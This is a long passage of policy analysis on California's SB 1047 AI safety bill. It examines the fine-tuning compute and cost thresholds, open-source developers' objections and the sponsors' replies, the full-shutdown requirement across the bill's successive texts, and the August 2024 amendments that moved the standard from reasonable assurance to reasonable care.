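To show the problem, the staff compared the amount of text used to train a model with the amount needed to fine-tune it. They measured both in tokens, the words and parts of words that a language model processes. GPT-4 was trained on 13 trillion tokens, according to leaked specifications that the staff thought might not be entirely reliable. OpenAI told customers that a model's behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples. At about 2,048 tokens each, 100 examples come to roughly 200,000 tokens.

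Thirteen trillion tokens is 65 million times as many as 200,000. For a given model, training compute grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens processed, so the ratio is about the same in FLOP. If a model took 10^26 FLOP to train on 13 trillion tokens, one pass through 200,000 tokens would take about 1.5 × 10^18. The fixed line was about 20 million times higher. An original developer would have had to consider fine-tuning of every size in between, from an afternoon's work on a hundred examples to a training run larger than the one the staff attributed to the leading models at the time.

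The comparison does not show that a small amount of fine-tuning can give a model dangerous new abilities. A change in behaviour can mean a different tone or a fixed answer format. More seriously, it can mean that the model stops refusing dangerous requests, but even then the model can only offer abilities it already has. Two hundred thousand tokens is about two books' worth of text, and the staff cited no evidence that so little could teach a harmless model to design a weapon. The word "guaranteeing" also overstated the developer's duty, which was to give "reasonable assurance". The amended text specified that this did not mean full or even practical certainty.

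If small amounts of fine-tuning do make a model dangerous, it is also unclear who should be responsible. One could conclude that the threshold should be much lower, so that whoever made the dangerous change is responsible for it. At the extreme, that would have turned hobbyists into developers who had to produce protocols and annual certifications. Or one could conclude that the original developer should test for cheap, well-known modifications, since it can reproduce them in a day. On that view, the staff's figures support leaving responsibility with the original developer at the low end. Their doubt is more persuasive near the top of the range, where a modifier might spend tens of millions of dollars on data that the original developer has never seen. The figure of nearly a third also applied only to the smallest covered models. For a 10^27 FLOP original, the developer was responsible for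 fine-tuning that used up to 3 percent of the original training compute.

The staff did not propose another number or explain why the committee had chosen 3 × 10^25 FLOP and why it preferred a fixed amount to a percentage. That figure is 30 percent of the 10^26 FLOP threshold, close to the old 25 percent, so the drafters may have converted the old percentage into a fixed amount and rounded up.

### Resetting the line from 2027

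To address its own doubt, the committee let a state body, the Frontier Model Division, change the threshold as evidence accumulated. The division had to issue regulations updating both the training and fine-tuning thresholds by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. If it missed the 2027 deadline, the original numbers stayed in force until it acted.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave reasons why the compute threshold might move up or down. The most advanced models of mid-2024 had used about a tenth of the compute that would make them covered, and the European Union had already set a comparable threshold at 10^25 FLOP. With better data and designs, a 10^25 FLOP model might eventually be able to cause a critical harm. But 10^26 FLOP models might also prove harmless, and testing them would waste effort once models a thousand times larger existed. The staff also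 expected researchers to learn how much fine-tuning compute it takes to make a safe model unsafe.

The division had to set thresholds that reflected technological developments, scientific literature and widely accepted national and international standards, and that targeted the models posing the greatest risk. It also had to consider how much compute had gone into models already identified as likely to cause critical harm, similar thresholds in federal rules, and comments from academics, industry and the open-source community. A new five-member Board of Frontier Models would supervise the division, with one seat reserved for someone from the open-source community.

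The committee did not let the division change the $100 million minimum, and the staff presented this as an important limit on the division's power. The minimum protected companies that trained models from scratch, because a model that cost less could not be covered however low the division set the training threshold. Companies that modified covered models had no such protection. If the division had concluded that 10^23 FLOP was enough to make a safe model unsafe, it could have set the fine-tuning threshold there, and many more companies would have become developers. According to the CalMatters transcript of the hearing, Ronak Daylami of the California Chamber of Commerce objected to the division's new authority to change the threshold and called the thresholds arbitrary. That worry was reasonable, at least for modifiers, and in August Wiener added a $10 million minimum for them that no agency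 could alter.

### What changed on 3 July

The 3 July version of the bill kept the June fine-tuning threshold, the division's power to change that threshold, the definition of a developer and the list of derivatives, but changed some of the consequences for the original developer.

One amendment addressed critics' concern in the spring about combined models. Under the July text, a catastrophe that followed from combining a covered model with other programs did not count as a critical harm unless the model had materially added to what those programs could do.

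The July print introduced the ban on using contracts to shift liability to users, including those who lightly modified a model. It also specified that a court order requiring a developer to modify, shut down or delete a model would cover only the derivatives the developer controlled. The June text had already limited the developer's shutdown capability in the same way.

### Did the bill favour incumbents?

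The trade group Chamber of Progress argued that the bill's treatment of derivatives would harm competition. In a letter printed by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the group wrote that the bill gave the largest incumbent models, and models built on them, "special treatment" that would "inevitably lead to fewer upstart ('non-derivative') models". If companies that build on existing models have no duties and companies that train their own have many, investors will prefer the first group, and the market will depend more and more on a few large suppliers.

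The argument was strong against the spring text, which let a laboratory add unlimited training to someone else's model without taking on the main duties. It still had some merit against the 5 June text, under which a company could have added 2 × 10^26 FLOP to a 10^27 FLOP model and left the original developer responsible. A competitor that used the same amount of compute to train its own model would have had to comply in full.

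The fixed compute threshold changed this. The table shows when a company would have had a developer's duties, depending on how much compute it used and which model it started from.

| Company's own compute (FLOP) | Trains its own model from scratch | Fine-tunes a covered model |
|---|---|---|
| Below 3 × 10^25 | No duties | No duties |
| 3 × 10^25 to 10^26 | No duties | Full duties |
| Above 10^26, costing over $100 million | Full duties | Full duties |

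In the middle row, the advantage is the reverse of what the group described. A company with 5 × 10^25 FLOP to spend would have avoided the bill by training its own model and come under it by building on an incumbent's. A company that used more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost of less than $100 million would have been in the same position. The June text did not give a company fewer duties for building on a covered model than for starting afresh at any level of compute. The letter used the terms "derivative" and "non-derivative", which the committee's amendments were about to remove, and was probably written with an earlier draft in mind.

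A different amendment better supports the group's conclusion. Until June, a company whose planned model was weaker than one that already had a limited duty exemption could claim an exemption too, which helped companies that were catching up. The committee abolished the exemption, partly because developers had to claim it before their model existed. After that, a newcomer that spent $110 million on a model no more capable than those already on sale needed the same protocol, tests and certifications as the market leader. But incumbents already had safety teams, and several had promised to do similar tests.

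The bill's opponents disagreed about who it would hurt. Chamber of Progress thought it was too generous to companies that built on other people's models. At the hearing, a witness from a San Diego weather-forecasting company worried that it would hurt those companies. He accepted that the bill would not cover his own model but, according to the CalMatters transcript, said that small firms could not build a business on a large model if its developer might have to shut it down because someone else had misused it.

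## Open-source developers' objections and the sponsors' replies

People who publish or build on open-weight models were among the bill's most persistent opponents, from April 2024 until the veto. Their main complaint was that the bill made the original developer responsible for what other people did with weights it could no longer control. Wiener replied in a series of public letters. The bill was amended during the dispute, so some objections that were accurate for one version no longer applied to the next.

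### What a developer can foresee

Jeremy Howard, who heads the research lab Answer.AI and co-wrote an early paper on fine-tuning language models, sent Wiener a personal submission on 29 April, when the 16 April version of the bill was current. In *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety*, Howard (2024) compared a model to a word processor, a calculator or a web browser. He argued that the maker of such a tool cannot ensure that nobody will use it to do harm, and that if the law makes the maker liable anyway, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams will make such tools.

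Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) made the same comparison in a joint letter of 8 August on the 3 July print of the bill. Mozilla makes the Firefox browser, EleutherAI is a research group that trains open models, and Hugging Face hosts such models online. They wrote that the developer of a word processor cannot give assurance that criminals will not use it to draft ransom notes, and that controlling the users of a general-purpose tool would intrude on their privacy.

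Their more specific complaint was about testing. The July text required a developer to specify in advance which tests and test results would provide "reasonable assurance" about its model and covered model derivatives, but it defined that phrase only by saying that it did not mean full or practical certainty. The text supported this objection, and the Assembly's privacy committee had already doubted that anyone could guarantee safety across such a wide range of fine-tuning. The comparison with a ransom note overstated the requirement. The bill asked for reasonable assurance that the model and its derivatives posed no unreasonable risk of a critical harm, not for a guarantee that nobody would misuse the model.

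Wiener's main answer was that only extreme harms counted. *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (Wiener, 20 May 2024) distinguished asking a model how to make a bomb, which a search engine can answer, from using one to design a new biological weapon. He called this a focus on marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds to what people can already do. A ransom note falls far below the level of extreme harm, and a kidnapper without a word processor can write one by hand.

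The 16 May version of the bill supported him, since it counted a capability as hazardous only if it made the harm significantly easier to cause. But in June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection removed that test because it excused too much. Committee staff gave the example of a robot that goes on a stabbing spree, whose maker might fall outside the bill because he could just as easily have used a knife himself. The replacement excluded only harms from information that was already publicly accessible.

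This made the word-processor comparison stronger in August than it had been in April. Suppose a group builds a weapon by its own methods and uses a covered model to translate messages and keep accounts. Under the May version of the bill, the model's developer could have replied that the group would have managed almost as easily without it. Under the July version, the Attorney General could have argued that the model "enabled" the attack. A court would probably have wanted a closer connection between the model and the attack. Wiener added "materially" later in August.

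The comparison also omits what a developer can find out. A company can test whether its model gives real help with a pathogen without knowing who will misuse the model or when. It can also try the cheap, familiar modifications before release.

### The user, the application or the model

Several critics wanted the law to address harmful uses of AI rather than its development. The California Chamber of Commerce, responding to the 5 June version of the bill, wrote that "liability should rest with the user who intended to do harm," as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist known for his online courses in machine learning, argued in *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* that the bill mistakenly regulated AI technology instead of its applications. Howard wanted the law to govern what people do with AI where errors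 are most dangerous, for example in medicine, the courts and essential public services. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024), which had investments in nearly 100 AI companies, wrote to Wiener on 2 August that federal law already punishes people who make weapons of mass destruction or carry out large cyberattacks.

Rules for applications work when someone openly runs the application, because a regulator can then inspect it, as with a hospital's diagnostic system or a utility's control software. But the bill was mainly about attackers, and a person who downloads weights to plan an attack on a power grid will not report this use to a regulator. Criminal law applies to that person and may deter some attackers, but it gives the company that trained the model no reason to test it first, and a convicted attacker will not be able to pay for $500 million of damage.

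Howard (2024) developed his argument in June, when the 5 June print of the bill was current. *What policy makers need to know about AI* used SB 1047 as a case study of a bill whose effect differed from its author's intention, and recommended that legislators regulate AI systems, not models. A system is the working product that someone builds around a model, which is a set of weights that does nothing by itself. In a later update, Howard reported that the Assembly privacy committee had told him the problem came from an error in a definition, and that the original definitions had been meant for systems.

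The bill's successive versions partly support this. The spring and June texts defined an "artificial intelligence model" as a kind of "system," confusing the two things he wanted to separate. In the enrolled text, the California Legislature applied that definition to "artificial intelligence" instead. This made the wording clearer but did not resolve his objection, because the duties still fell on whoever trained a model above the threshold, and a developer still had to assess the model before publishing the weights alone.

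Wiener (2024) pointed out in his reply, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, dated 1 July, that anyone injured by a model of any size could already sue its developer under ordinary negligence law, while SB 1047 let only the Attorney General sue, and only over the largest models. He overstated the limit by writing that the Attorney General could sue only if a catastrophe occurred. His May letter had described a power to stop a release that posed an imminent threat, and the 5 June version of the bill did not require harm for civil penalties.

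Andreessen Horowitz replied that existing liability was narrower than he suggested, because a contract between developer and user usually bars negligence claims for purely economic loss. That is a fair point about a business whose software fails, but it matters much less after an attack with mass casualties, where the victims have suffered physical harm and never signed a contract with the developer. The firm was right that the bill added to existing law, since negligence law does not require anyone to write a safety protocol or hire an auditor.

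### Did people who modified models have duties?

In his May letter, Wiener promised that the bill would not require anything of a garage startup or a teenager "tinkering with open model weights at home." The bill was designed to work that way, although some duties in the spring text may have applied to people who modified models. The June amendments removed those duties.

Andreessen Horowitz wrote in August that, in practice, anyone who modified a covered model in any way would be subject to the law. The firm relied on the definition of a covered model derivative in the 3 July version of the bill, but it confused the things the bill covered with the people who had duties under it. The definition set no minimum for changes other than fine-tuning, so a startup that connected a covered model to a search tool did create a derivative. However, the bill imposed duties only on those who had trained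 a covered model or fine-tuned one past the threshold, so the original developer was responsible for the startup's product.

The letter also misapplied the fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, which applied only to compute spent on fine-tuning a model that was already covered. It counted at least three existing models above that figure, naming Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and probably GPT-4, and predicted that the number of covered models would at least triple within the year. Companies had trained these three from scratch, and the threshold for such models was 10^26 FLOP. Wiener had noted a month earlier that no publicly released model had reached that threshold.

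The firm was correct on a narrower point. Wiener had written more than once that the bill covered only models costing over $100 million to train, but under the July version a modifier could become a developer by fine-tuning alone, with no minimum cost. His own letter acknowledged this in another passage. The $10 million minimum added later in August resolved this objection.

The firm also argued that the $100 million threshold did not protect startups, since several that it funded had raised more than that. But the threshold applied to the market price of the compute for a single model, not to the money a company had raised. A company that raised $150 million and spent it on staff, offices and a dozen smaller models would not have met it. A startup that put over $100 million of compute into one model would have had the same duties as Google.

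Some critics still made the broader claim after the August amendments. From the New World's *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill* conceded that the bill had improved but said its fines could bankrupt any individual or small company. However, the maximum civil penalties were percentages of the cost of training compute, and only those who spent more than $10 million on that compute could count as developers under the bill. A small company could still have suffered indirectly if the firms whose weights it used stopped publishing them.

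### The feared loss of open releases

Large companies supply most of the powerful open weights because few others can afford to train them. Howard pointed to Llama 3 70B, one of the strongest open models of the time, which the Californian company Meta had created. Researchers and small firms adapt models like this. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face cited medical chatbots and chemistry models as examples of what openness had made possible, and warned that the bill would directly harm the researchers, academics, and small businesses that depend on open-source technology.

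The *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* (2024), which opponents wrote in June 2024, extended the argument to safety. It said open models had been essential to research on safety and interpretability, the study of how a model produces its outputs. Such research often requires a model's weights, which outside researchers cannot get from a company that only sells access. If frontier companies stopped publishing weights, outsiders would have to study older and weaker models. In August, Zoe Lofgren of California, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, told Wiener that the bill's treatment of open-source models could have unintended consequences (Lofgren 2024).

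Wiener replied that almost all open-source developers would face no requirements, because no public model had been trained with 10^26 FLOP. He also said that the biggest companies had already promised the White House they would do the safety tests the bill required, so it would add little new for them.

The first answer was accurate in 2024 but would soon have become outdated. Andreessen Horowitz cited an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the compute used to train AI models was growing about 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a company that had just released an open model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP would pass 10^26 in about ten months. The model also had to cost more than $100 million to be covered, so falling compute prices would have delayed coverage somewhat. Even so, the critics had good reason to focus more on Meta's next model than on its current one.

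It is hard to say how much the duties would have discouraged such a company. In June, an evaluator gave the Assembly an estimate that testing would cost a few percent of a $100 million training run. The legal risk may have mattered more. A company that sells access earns money from each use and can watch for abuse, while one that gives its weights away gets no direct payment from strangers' copies and would still have been responsible for most of them. Even a small chance of a large penalty might have persuaded its lawyers that publication was not worth it. But a company that publishes weights to attract developers or weaken its competitors may value those benefits enough to accept the risk.

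Andreessen Horowitz argued that companies do hold products back, citing recent announcements by Apple and Meta that they would not offer some AI models in the European Union because of its regulations. This shows that the fear had some basis, but it is weak evidence about SB 1047, a different law with a much narrower subject. Withholding open weights from California alone would also have achieved little, because Californians could download them once they were on the internet, and Wiener maintained that the bill applied to any developer that did business in the state. The firm disputed Wiener's reading because the bill's text did not mention doing business in California. A cautious company would have had to choose between publishing the weights everywhere and not publishing them at all.

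### Was it a ban above the threshold?

The *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* called the bill a "gradual legislated phasing out of open-source AI" near the frontier. In a passage that Wiener quoted in his July reply, Y Combinator, a San Francisco firm that funds startups, feared that the duties to build a shutdown capability and test for danger might amount to a "de facto ban" on open-source development. Wiener said it was false that the bill would effectively ban open-source releases.

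No version of the bill prohibited open release as such. A company could publish a covered model's weights if it had met its duties and no unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. If testing showed no dangerous capability even after expert fine-tuning, the company could document the results and release the model. Wiener wrote in May that the next generation of frontier models probably would not have such capabilities, and that perhaps no model ever would, in which case developers would have little to do beyond testing.

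Senator Scott Wiener's letters played down the bill's conditional prohibition on releasing models. In May he wrote that the bill "doesn't ban training or deployment of any models" and that a developer who found hazardous capabilities had to take reasonable precautions. The May version of the bill also required the developer to "refrain" from release if an unreasonable risk remained. In June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection worried that "refrain" might only mean trying one's best, and changed the wording to say that a developer "shall not" release such a model.

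That prohibition would have affected open and closed developers differently. If a model can give substantial help with a biological weapon, a company that keeps the weights private can train it to refuse, screen its answers, and close the accounts of people who keep asking. The company may then be able to show that the remaining risk is reasonable. If it publishes the weights, users can switch off the screening and fine-tune the refusals away, often at little cost. Few safeguards survive publication, and the best of them is to build the model without the dangerous ability. The bill would therefore probably have let developers offer some models to the public but forbidden them to publish the weights.

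Critics described the bill's effect on this point correctly, whichever version they read, but supporters thought that effect was desirable. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing about the 5 June version, argued that if any fine-tuning ended the original developer's responsibility, there would in effect be no rules for open models. An open developer cannot correct a mistake after release, and it knows when it publishes the weights that strangers will modify them. A duty to take reasonable care when releasing a model does not require the developer to control what others do with it afterwards.

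This reply is persuasive when a model adds a serious danger that its developer could have discovered, but less so when tests cannot settle the matter. A developer that must give assurance about every derivative up to 3 × 10^25 FLOP, under a standard nobody has yet interpreted, may keep a harmless model closed to be safe. How much the bill would act as a "ban" therefore depended partly on how soon models would become dangerous and how reliably developers could tell, neither of which anyone knew in 2024. It also depended on the legal standard, and in August Wiener replaced reasonable assurance with reasonable care, a test courts already knew.

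The two sides also disagreed about whether the bill helped open source. Wiener cited a new advisory committee on open-source AI and a seat for the open-source community on the board that would supervise the regulator. Andreessen Horowitz replied that neither was a protection, and that the committee's guidelines could only add to developers' burdens because a court might treat them as a measure of reasonable conduct. The firm was right that a committee is not a protection, since it lets people give their views but does not exempt them from any requirement. Its claim about the guidelines is doubtful, because a developer could also cite guidelines it had followed as evidence of reasonable care. The June text also limited the committee's evaluation guidelines to open models that lacked the ability to cause critical harms.

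Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face raised a smaller problem with the definition of an open-source model, which required that people could freely modify and redistribute it. Many companies publish weights under licences that forbid certain uses, and the three organisations wanted the definition to include models released this way. Developers' duties did not depend on the definition, so broadening it would have changed who benefited from the advisory committee's work but not who was responsible for a derivative.

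### The shutdown duty

The exception for copies outside a developer's control was more useful to open source than the committee or the board seat, and its wording was not right until August.

Critics called the bill's "full shutdown" requirement a kill switch and feared that every open model would need a hidden mechanism through which its maker could disable it. The spring text gave grounds for this fear, and for Howard's April objection to "mandatory shutdowns", because it covered copies held by "a person" and not only those held by the developer. But the duty lasted only until the model received a positive safety determination or, from 16 April, an exemption. Even under the literal reading, a developer could publish a model's weights without a shutdown capability if it had tested the finished model, ruled out hazardous capabilities and filed the certificate.

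In his open letter of 20 May, Wiener wrote that the requirement applied only while a model was in the original developer's possession, and that he had deliberately drafted it so that open-source developers could comply. He may well have intended this, but the 16 May print of the bill still used the words "a person" rather than the original developer.

The 5 June version of the bill was the first to limit the duty in writing, but the duty still applied to copies held by computing cluster operators as well as by the original developer. This created a new problem, because strangers often run open models on rented clusters, and those copies would have counted. Another clause, which seems to have solved this, excluded any covered model that people could access under a licence that was neither granted at the licensor's discretion nor separately negotiated by the parties. A standard open licence,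 which anyone can accept by downloading the files, fits that description.

thezvi thought the exception was now impossible to miss, and pointed out that the same print also ended a developer's duty to report safety incidents where its control ended. The California Chamber of Commerce still found the licence clause "unnecessarily difficult to interpret" and altogether insufficient. It was indeed hard to follow. A company selling access on standard terms might even have tried to use it for its own paid service, which would have defeated the purpose of the duty.

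The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replaced the whole definition of full shutdown in the text printed on 20 June. The term now meant stopping "any of" three things: the training of a covered model, a covered model, and all covered model derivatives "controlled by a developer." The staff explained that a company could build the shutdown capability into the hardware that trained or ran a model rather than into the model itself. They assured the open-source community that the models people downloaded would not contain "an immutable kill switch." The limit to what a developer controlled became more important because the same amendments abolished the limited duty exemption, so every covered model now needed a shutdown capability, including those that tests had shown to be harmless.

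On 1 July Wiener wrote that the change made it "crystal clear" that the requirement ended once a model left the developer's possession. Andreessen Horowitz disagreed. The firm noted that in the 3 July version of the bill, the words "controlled by a developer" applied only to derivatives, and concluded that the requirement applied to every covered model, whoever controlled it.

The firm was right about the grammar, but the consequence was smaller than it suggested. The bill defined an unmodified copy of a covered model as a derivative, so when a company published weights, the copies other people received came under the item limited to the developer's control. The item without that limit would have mattered mainly in unusual cases, such as a company selling a finished model and keeping nothing. Wiener's description still did not quite match the printed bill. He repeated it on 11 August in *Response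 to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (Wiener, 2024), telling Lofgren, who had raised the kill switch in her own letter, that the bill was "clear" on the point.

Later that month he fixed the wording. In *Guide to SB 1047*, Mowshowitz, again writing as thezvi, described the amended definition, which added "controlled by a developer" to the item on covered models and changed "any of" to "all of." The second change closed a loophole, since a company could have argued under the old wording that it complied if it could stop only its training run.

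| Text (2024) | What a full shutdown had to stop | Strangers' copies of an open model |
|---|---|---|
| Spring prints | The model, its copies and its derivatives on computers held by "a person" | Included, if read literally |
| 5 June | The same, on computers held by the original developer or a cluster operator | Excluded, except perhaps on clusters if the licence was not a standard one |
| 20 June and 3 July | Any of: training, a covered model, derivatives controlled by a developer | Excluded as derivatives, though the limit did not apply to "a covered model" |
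| August and enrolled | All of: training, covered models and derivatives controlled by a developer | Excluded |

The enrolled text still contained an ambiguity because it said "a developer" where "the developer" would have been more exact. If Google ran a copy of Meta's model, that copy would literally be under the control of "a developer", even though Meta did not control it. A court would almost certainly have read the phrase to mean the developer with the duty.

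Andreessen Horowitz also argued that a kill switch would weaken security, because hackers could exploit it like a backdoor in encryption software. This would be a serious objection to a mechanism inside the weights, but the bill required the ability to shut a model down and did not specify how to provide it. A company that runs a model on its own servers can stop the program or cut the power. The firm added that nobody could know before training whether a model would be covered, so every developer would need the switch. But developers plan and budget for training runs large enough to be covered, and a developer that expected to spend $20 million would have had no reason to prepare.

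The businesses most exposed to a shutdown were customers of closed models. If a developer stopped its service, or a court ordered it to, a startup using the model over the internet would lose access at once. A startup running its own copy of published weights would not, because the shutdown duty and, from July, any court order did not extend beyond derivatives the developer controlled. Wiener had claimed in May that the provision was friendlier to open-source developers than to closed ones, and by the end this was true for their users as well. The enrolled text gave closed-model customers some help by requiring developers to consider, before a shutdown, whether it could disrupt critical infrastructure.

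The June text provided a limited way to shut down copies of a model held by other people. The operator of a large computing cluster had to be able to shut down the resources of a customer who rented enough compute to train a covered model, including resources used to run one. This would not have affected someone running a copy on a few machines of their own. thezvi considered that gap a real danger, because nobody could stop every copy of an open model if that became necessary, and the bill did not make its developer responsible for that. For an open model, the bill therefore relied almost entirely on the developer's tests and judgement before it published the weights.

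## August 2024: the ten-million-dollar test and the narrowing of liability

On 15 August the Assembly's Appropriations Committee passed SB 1047 with a set of amendments that Wiener announced the same day. The legislature wrote them into the text on 19 August and amended the bill again on 22 August (FastDemocracy, 2024). For modified models, the amendments set a $10 million minimum below which a modifier could never count as a developer, and they reduced the original developer's responsibility for other people's versions.

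The 19 August print introduced the new definitions and most of the new wording on care and causation, as a comparison with the 3 July text in LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2024) shows. The 22 August print kept those definitions. Its visible changes concern the membership of the board that was to supervise the bill's regulations, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024).

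### A minimum that no agency could change

Until August, a modifier became a developer by using at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP to fine-tune a covered model, whatever the cost. The 19 August version of the bill also required that this compute cost more than $10 million at the average cloud price when the fine-tuning began. The modifier had to make a reasonable estimate of that cost. Because the bill used market prices, a company that owned its chips could not count only what it paid for electricity.

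The cost test counted only spending on compute, not what a modifier paid experts to write training examples. One of the spring proposals would have moved responsibility to a modifier who met either a compute test or a spending test. The August amendment required a modifier to meet both, so it could only reduce the number of modifiers with duties.

In the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin, senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, presented the ten-million-dollar minimum as further protection for open source. He stressed that it was permanent because no government agency could change it. Wiener's press release described the minimum as protecting startups that fine-tune open models, and predicted that the overwhelming majority of them would have no obligations. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns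 on AI risk, noted that no model available in August 2024 was covered yet, so none of these startups had obligations at that time.

The ten-million-dollar figure was "permanent" in the sense that regulators could not change it, though a later legislature could still have done so. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a guide to the amended bill, confirms that the Government Operations Agency, which took over the yearly updates from the abolished Frontier Model Division, could change only the compute thresholds.

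### How the two tests worked together

At 2024 prices, the dollar test made no immediate difference. If 10^26 FLOP costs $100 million, then 3 × 10^25 FLOP costs $30 million, so anyone who reaches the compute threshold has already spent three times the $10 million minimum. The test begins to matter only when 10^26 FLOP costs less than about $33 million.

| Price of 10^26 FLOP | Cost of 3 × 10^25 FLOP | What $10 million buys (FLOP) | What a modifier must use to become a developer (FLOP) |
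|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $30 million | 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 |
| $70 million | $21 million | 1.4 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 |
| $33.3 million | $10 million | 3 × 10^25 | just over 3 × 10^25 |
| $10 million | $3 million | 10^26 | just over 10^26 |
| $1 million | $300,000 | 10^27 | just over 10^27 |

The $70 million row uses the lower of Jack Clark's two estimates from the spring. At that estimate, prices would have had to fall by a little more than half before the dollar test exempted anyone. At his higher estimate of $110 million, they would have had to fall by about 70 percent.

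The same limit can be expressed as an hourly rent per chip. Nvidia's H100, a leading training chip in 2024, has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second at the 16-bit precision common in training. If a real run achieves 40 percent of that, one chip performs 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP an hour, and 3 × 10^25 FLOP takes about 20.8 million chip-hours. Ten million dollars would pay for those hours at 48 cents each. At any higher rent, a modifier who reached the compute threshold would also have spent more than $10 million. Less precise arithmetic that doubled the chip's speed would raise the break-even rent to 96 cents.

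The amendment's more immediate effect was to limit the agency's reach. Under the July text, the agency could have lowered the threshold to 10^23 FLOP, which would cost about $100,000 if 10^26 FLOP cost $100 million. At the same price, the $10 million minimum would have prevented it from reaching anyone who used less than 10^25 FLOP.

As compute became cheaper, this protection would have covered larger modifications. At a tenth of the original price, $10 million buys 10^26 FLOP. A modifier could then take a covered model trained with just over 10^26 FLOP, do almost as much training again, and still not be a developer. The sponsors seem to have intended the original developer to remain responsible for such a version, although the wording of the derivative definition leaves some doubt. If the original developer did remain responsible, cheaper compute would have steadily increased how much of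 other people's work it had to answer for. The agency could not have corrected this, because lowering the compute threshold has no effect when the $10 million test is what keeps a modifier from being a developer.

Whether that is a defect depends on what the threshold is for. The danger of a modified model presumably depends on what the modifier did to it rather than on the price of the computing, since 10^26 FLOP has the same effect at any price. But the burden of compliance depends on the modifier's budget. An evaluator had told the Assembly in June that testing for dangerous capabilities cost up to several million dollars. A $3 million test would cost 30 percent as much as a $10 million fine-tuning run, but three times as much as a $1 million run. The dollar test is therefore easy to defend as a way to spare people who cannot afford to comply, though it is probably a poor way to find the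 modifications that most need testing.

Falling prices would also have benefited companies that trained models from scratch, since their $100 million minimum would have bought more compute. If 10^26 FLOP cost $100 million, a modifier would have become a developer at 30 percent of the compute required for a company training from scratch. If prices fell to a third of that level, the figure would have dropped to 10 percent and stayed there as prices fell further, unless the agency raised the compute thresholds.

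### Only the modifier's own compute counts

The June text left unclear whether a modifier had to add an earlier modifier's compute to its own. Calvin pointed out that this mattered particularly for open models, which may have had an unknown amount of fine-tuning before release, so someone who downloads one cannot know how close it is to the threshold. Under the amended bill, a person had duties only after personally doing the full threshold amount of fine-tuning.

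The 19 August print changed the definition of a developer. Under the July text, a modifier became a developer by fine-tuning "an existing covered model" with sufficient compute. The August text also covered fine-tuning a covered model derivative, and it required the fine-tuning to exceed both a compute threshold and a cost threshold. A modifier no longer had to worry about what earlier modifiers had done, but a company that started from somebody's lightly modified copy could not argue that it had never fine-tuned a covered model itself.

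If one company fine-tunes an open covered model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP and an unconnected startup adds another 2 × 10^25, neither is a developer. If the startup instead adds 4 × 10^25 at a cost of $28 million, its own fine-tuning makes it a developer.

Two companies that wanted to use 4 × 10^25 FLOP could try to exploit the rule by each doing half the work and passing the weights from one to the other. Calvin said common-law standards would stop people from coordinating their runs to evade the threshold. The bill's definition of "person" addressed the problem more directly, because it included any nongovernmental "group of persons acting in concert", a phrase already in the July print. Two companies with such an agreement would probably have counted as one person that had used 4 × 10^25 FLOP.

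Calvin described people who coordinate to evade the law, but the definition was broader because it did not require that motive. A dozen universities that openly pooled their grants to fine-tune a covered model could also have counted as a group acting in concert, and therefore as a developer, even if they had no thought of avoiding the bill. That seems reasonable, since a joint project can organise joint testing. But it means the own-compute rule protected people who worked separately and did not protect collaborative open-source projects as a category.

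Neither the definition nor the common law would have covered a chain of unrelated groups, each improving the previous group's version of a model. If ten such groups each used 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP, they would together have added nearly three times the compute of a model at the 10^26 threshold, and none of them would have been a developer. Long chains were unlikely at 2024 prices, because each group would have had to spend more than $20 million and then publish its work, but they would have become more plausible as prices fell.

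### From reasonable assurance to reasonable care

The remaining amendments concerned the original developer, which was still responsible for all derivatives below the threshold. In the July text, as LegiScan reproduces it, the developer's protocol had to provide "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a covered model or derivative that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The protocol also had to name tests and results that would be enough to give that assurance about derivatives. The August text instead required the developer to take "reasonable care" to avoid producing such a model, and to take reasonable care in its testing procedure to evaluate whether derivatives posed an unreasonable risk.

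The July text required assurance about the result, while the August text required care in what the developer did. The difference matters most for modified models, because the developer must answer for a model it has never seen. Suppose a developer hires experts to fine-tune its model on published weapons research, and they find that the model gives no useful help. A year after release, a stranger produces a dangerous version using a technique nobody had thought of. Under the July text, the Attorney General could have argued that the developer's tests had plainly been insufficient. Under the August text, the main question would have been whether a reasonable developer would have tried something similar before release, and the developer would have had a good defense if the technique did not yet exist.

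Calvin gave much the same reason, writing that models can behave unexpectedly and that nobody can foresee every harm. He added that reasonable care is the most common standard in existing liability law.

The bill also gave courts four considerations for judging a developer's care, which the California Legislature set out in the enrolled text as "relevant but not conclusive":

- the quality of the developer's safety and security protocol
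- how faithfully the developer followed it
- whether it was worse than, comparable to or better than the protocols of developers of comparably powerful models
- how rigorously the developer investigated and managed the risk of critical harm.

The comparison with other developers could have disadvantaged publishers of open weights. A company that keeps its weights private will list measures in its protocol, such as screening answers, that a publisher of weights cannot apply to other people's copies. Because the bill did not specify which measures to compare, a court might have found the publisher's protocol inferior for lacking these, or might have compared only the testing that both could do before release.

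The August version also gave developers more time to specify their tests. The July text required them to do so before training began. Under the August version, they had to identify a testing procedure before training but could record the specific tests and results later, before release. This helped with derivatives, since new ways to modify a model may appear during the months it takes to train one. It also partly addressed the objection to advance testing requirements that Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face had raised on 8 August.

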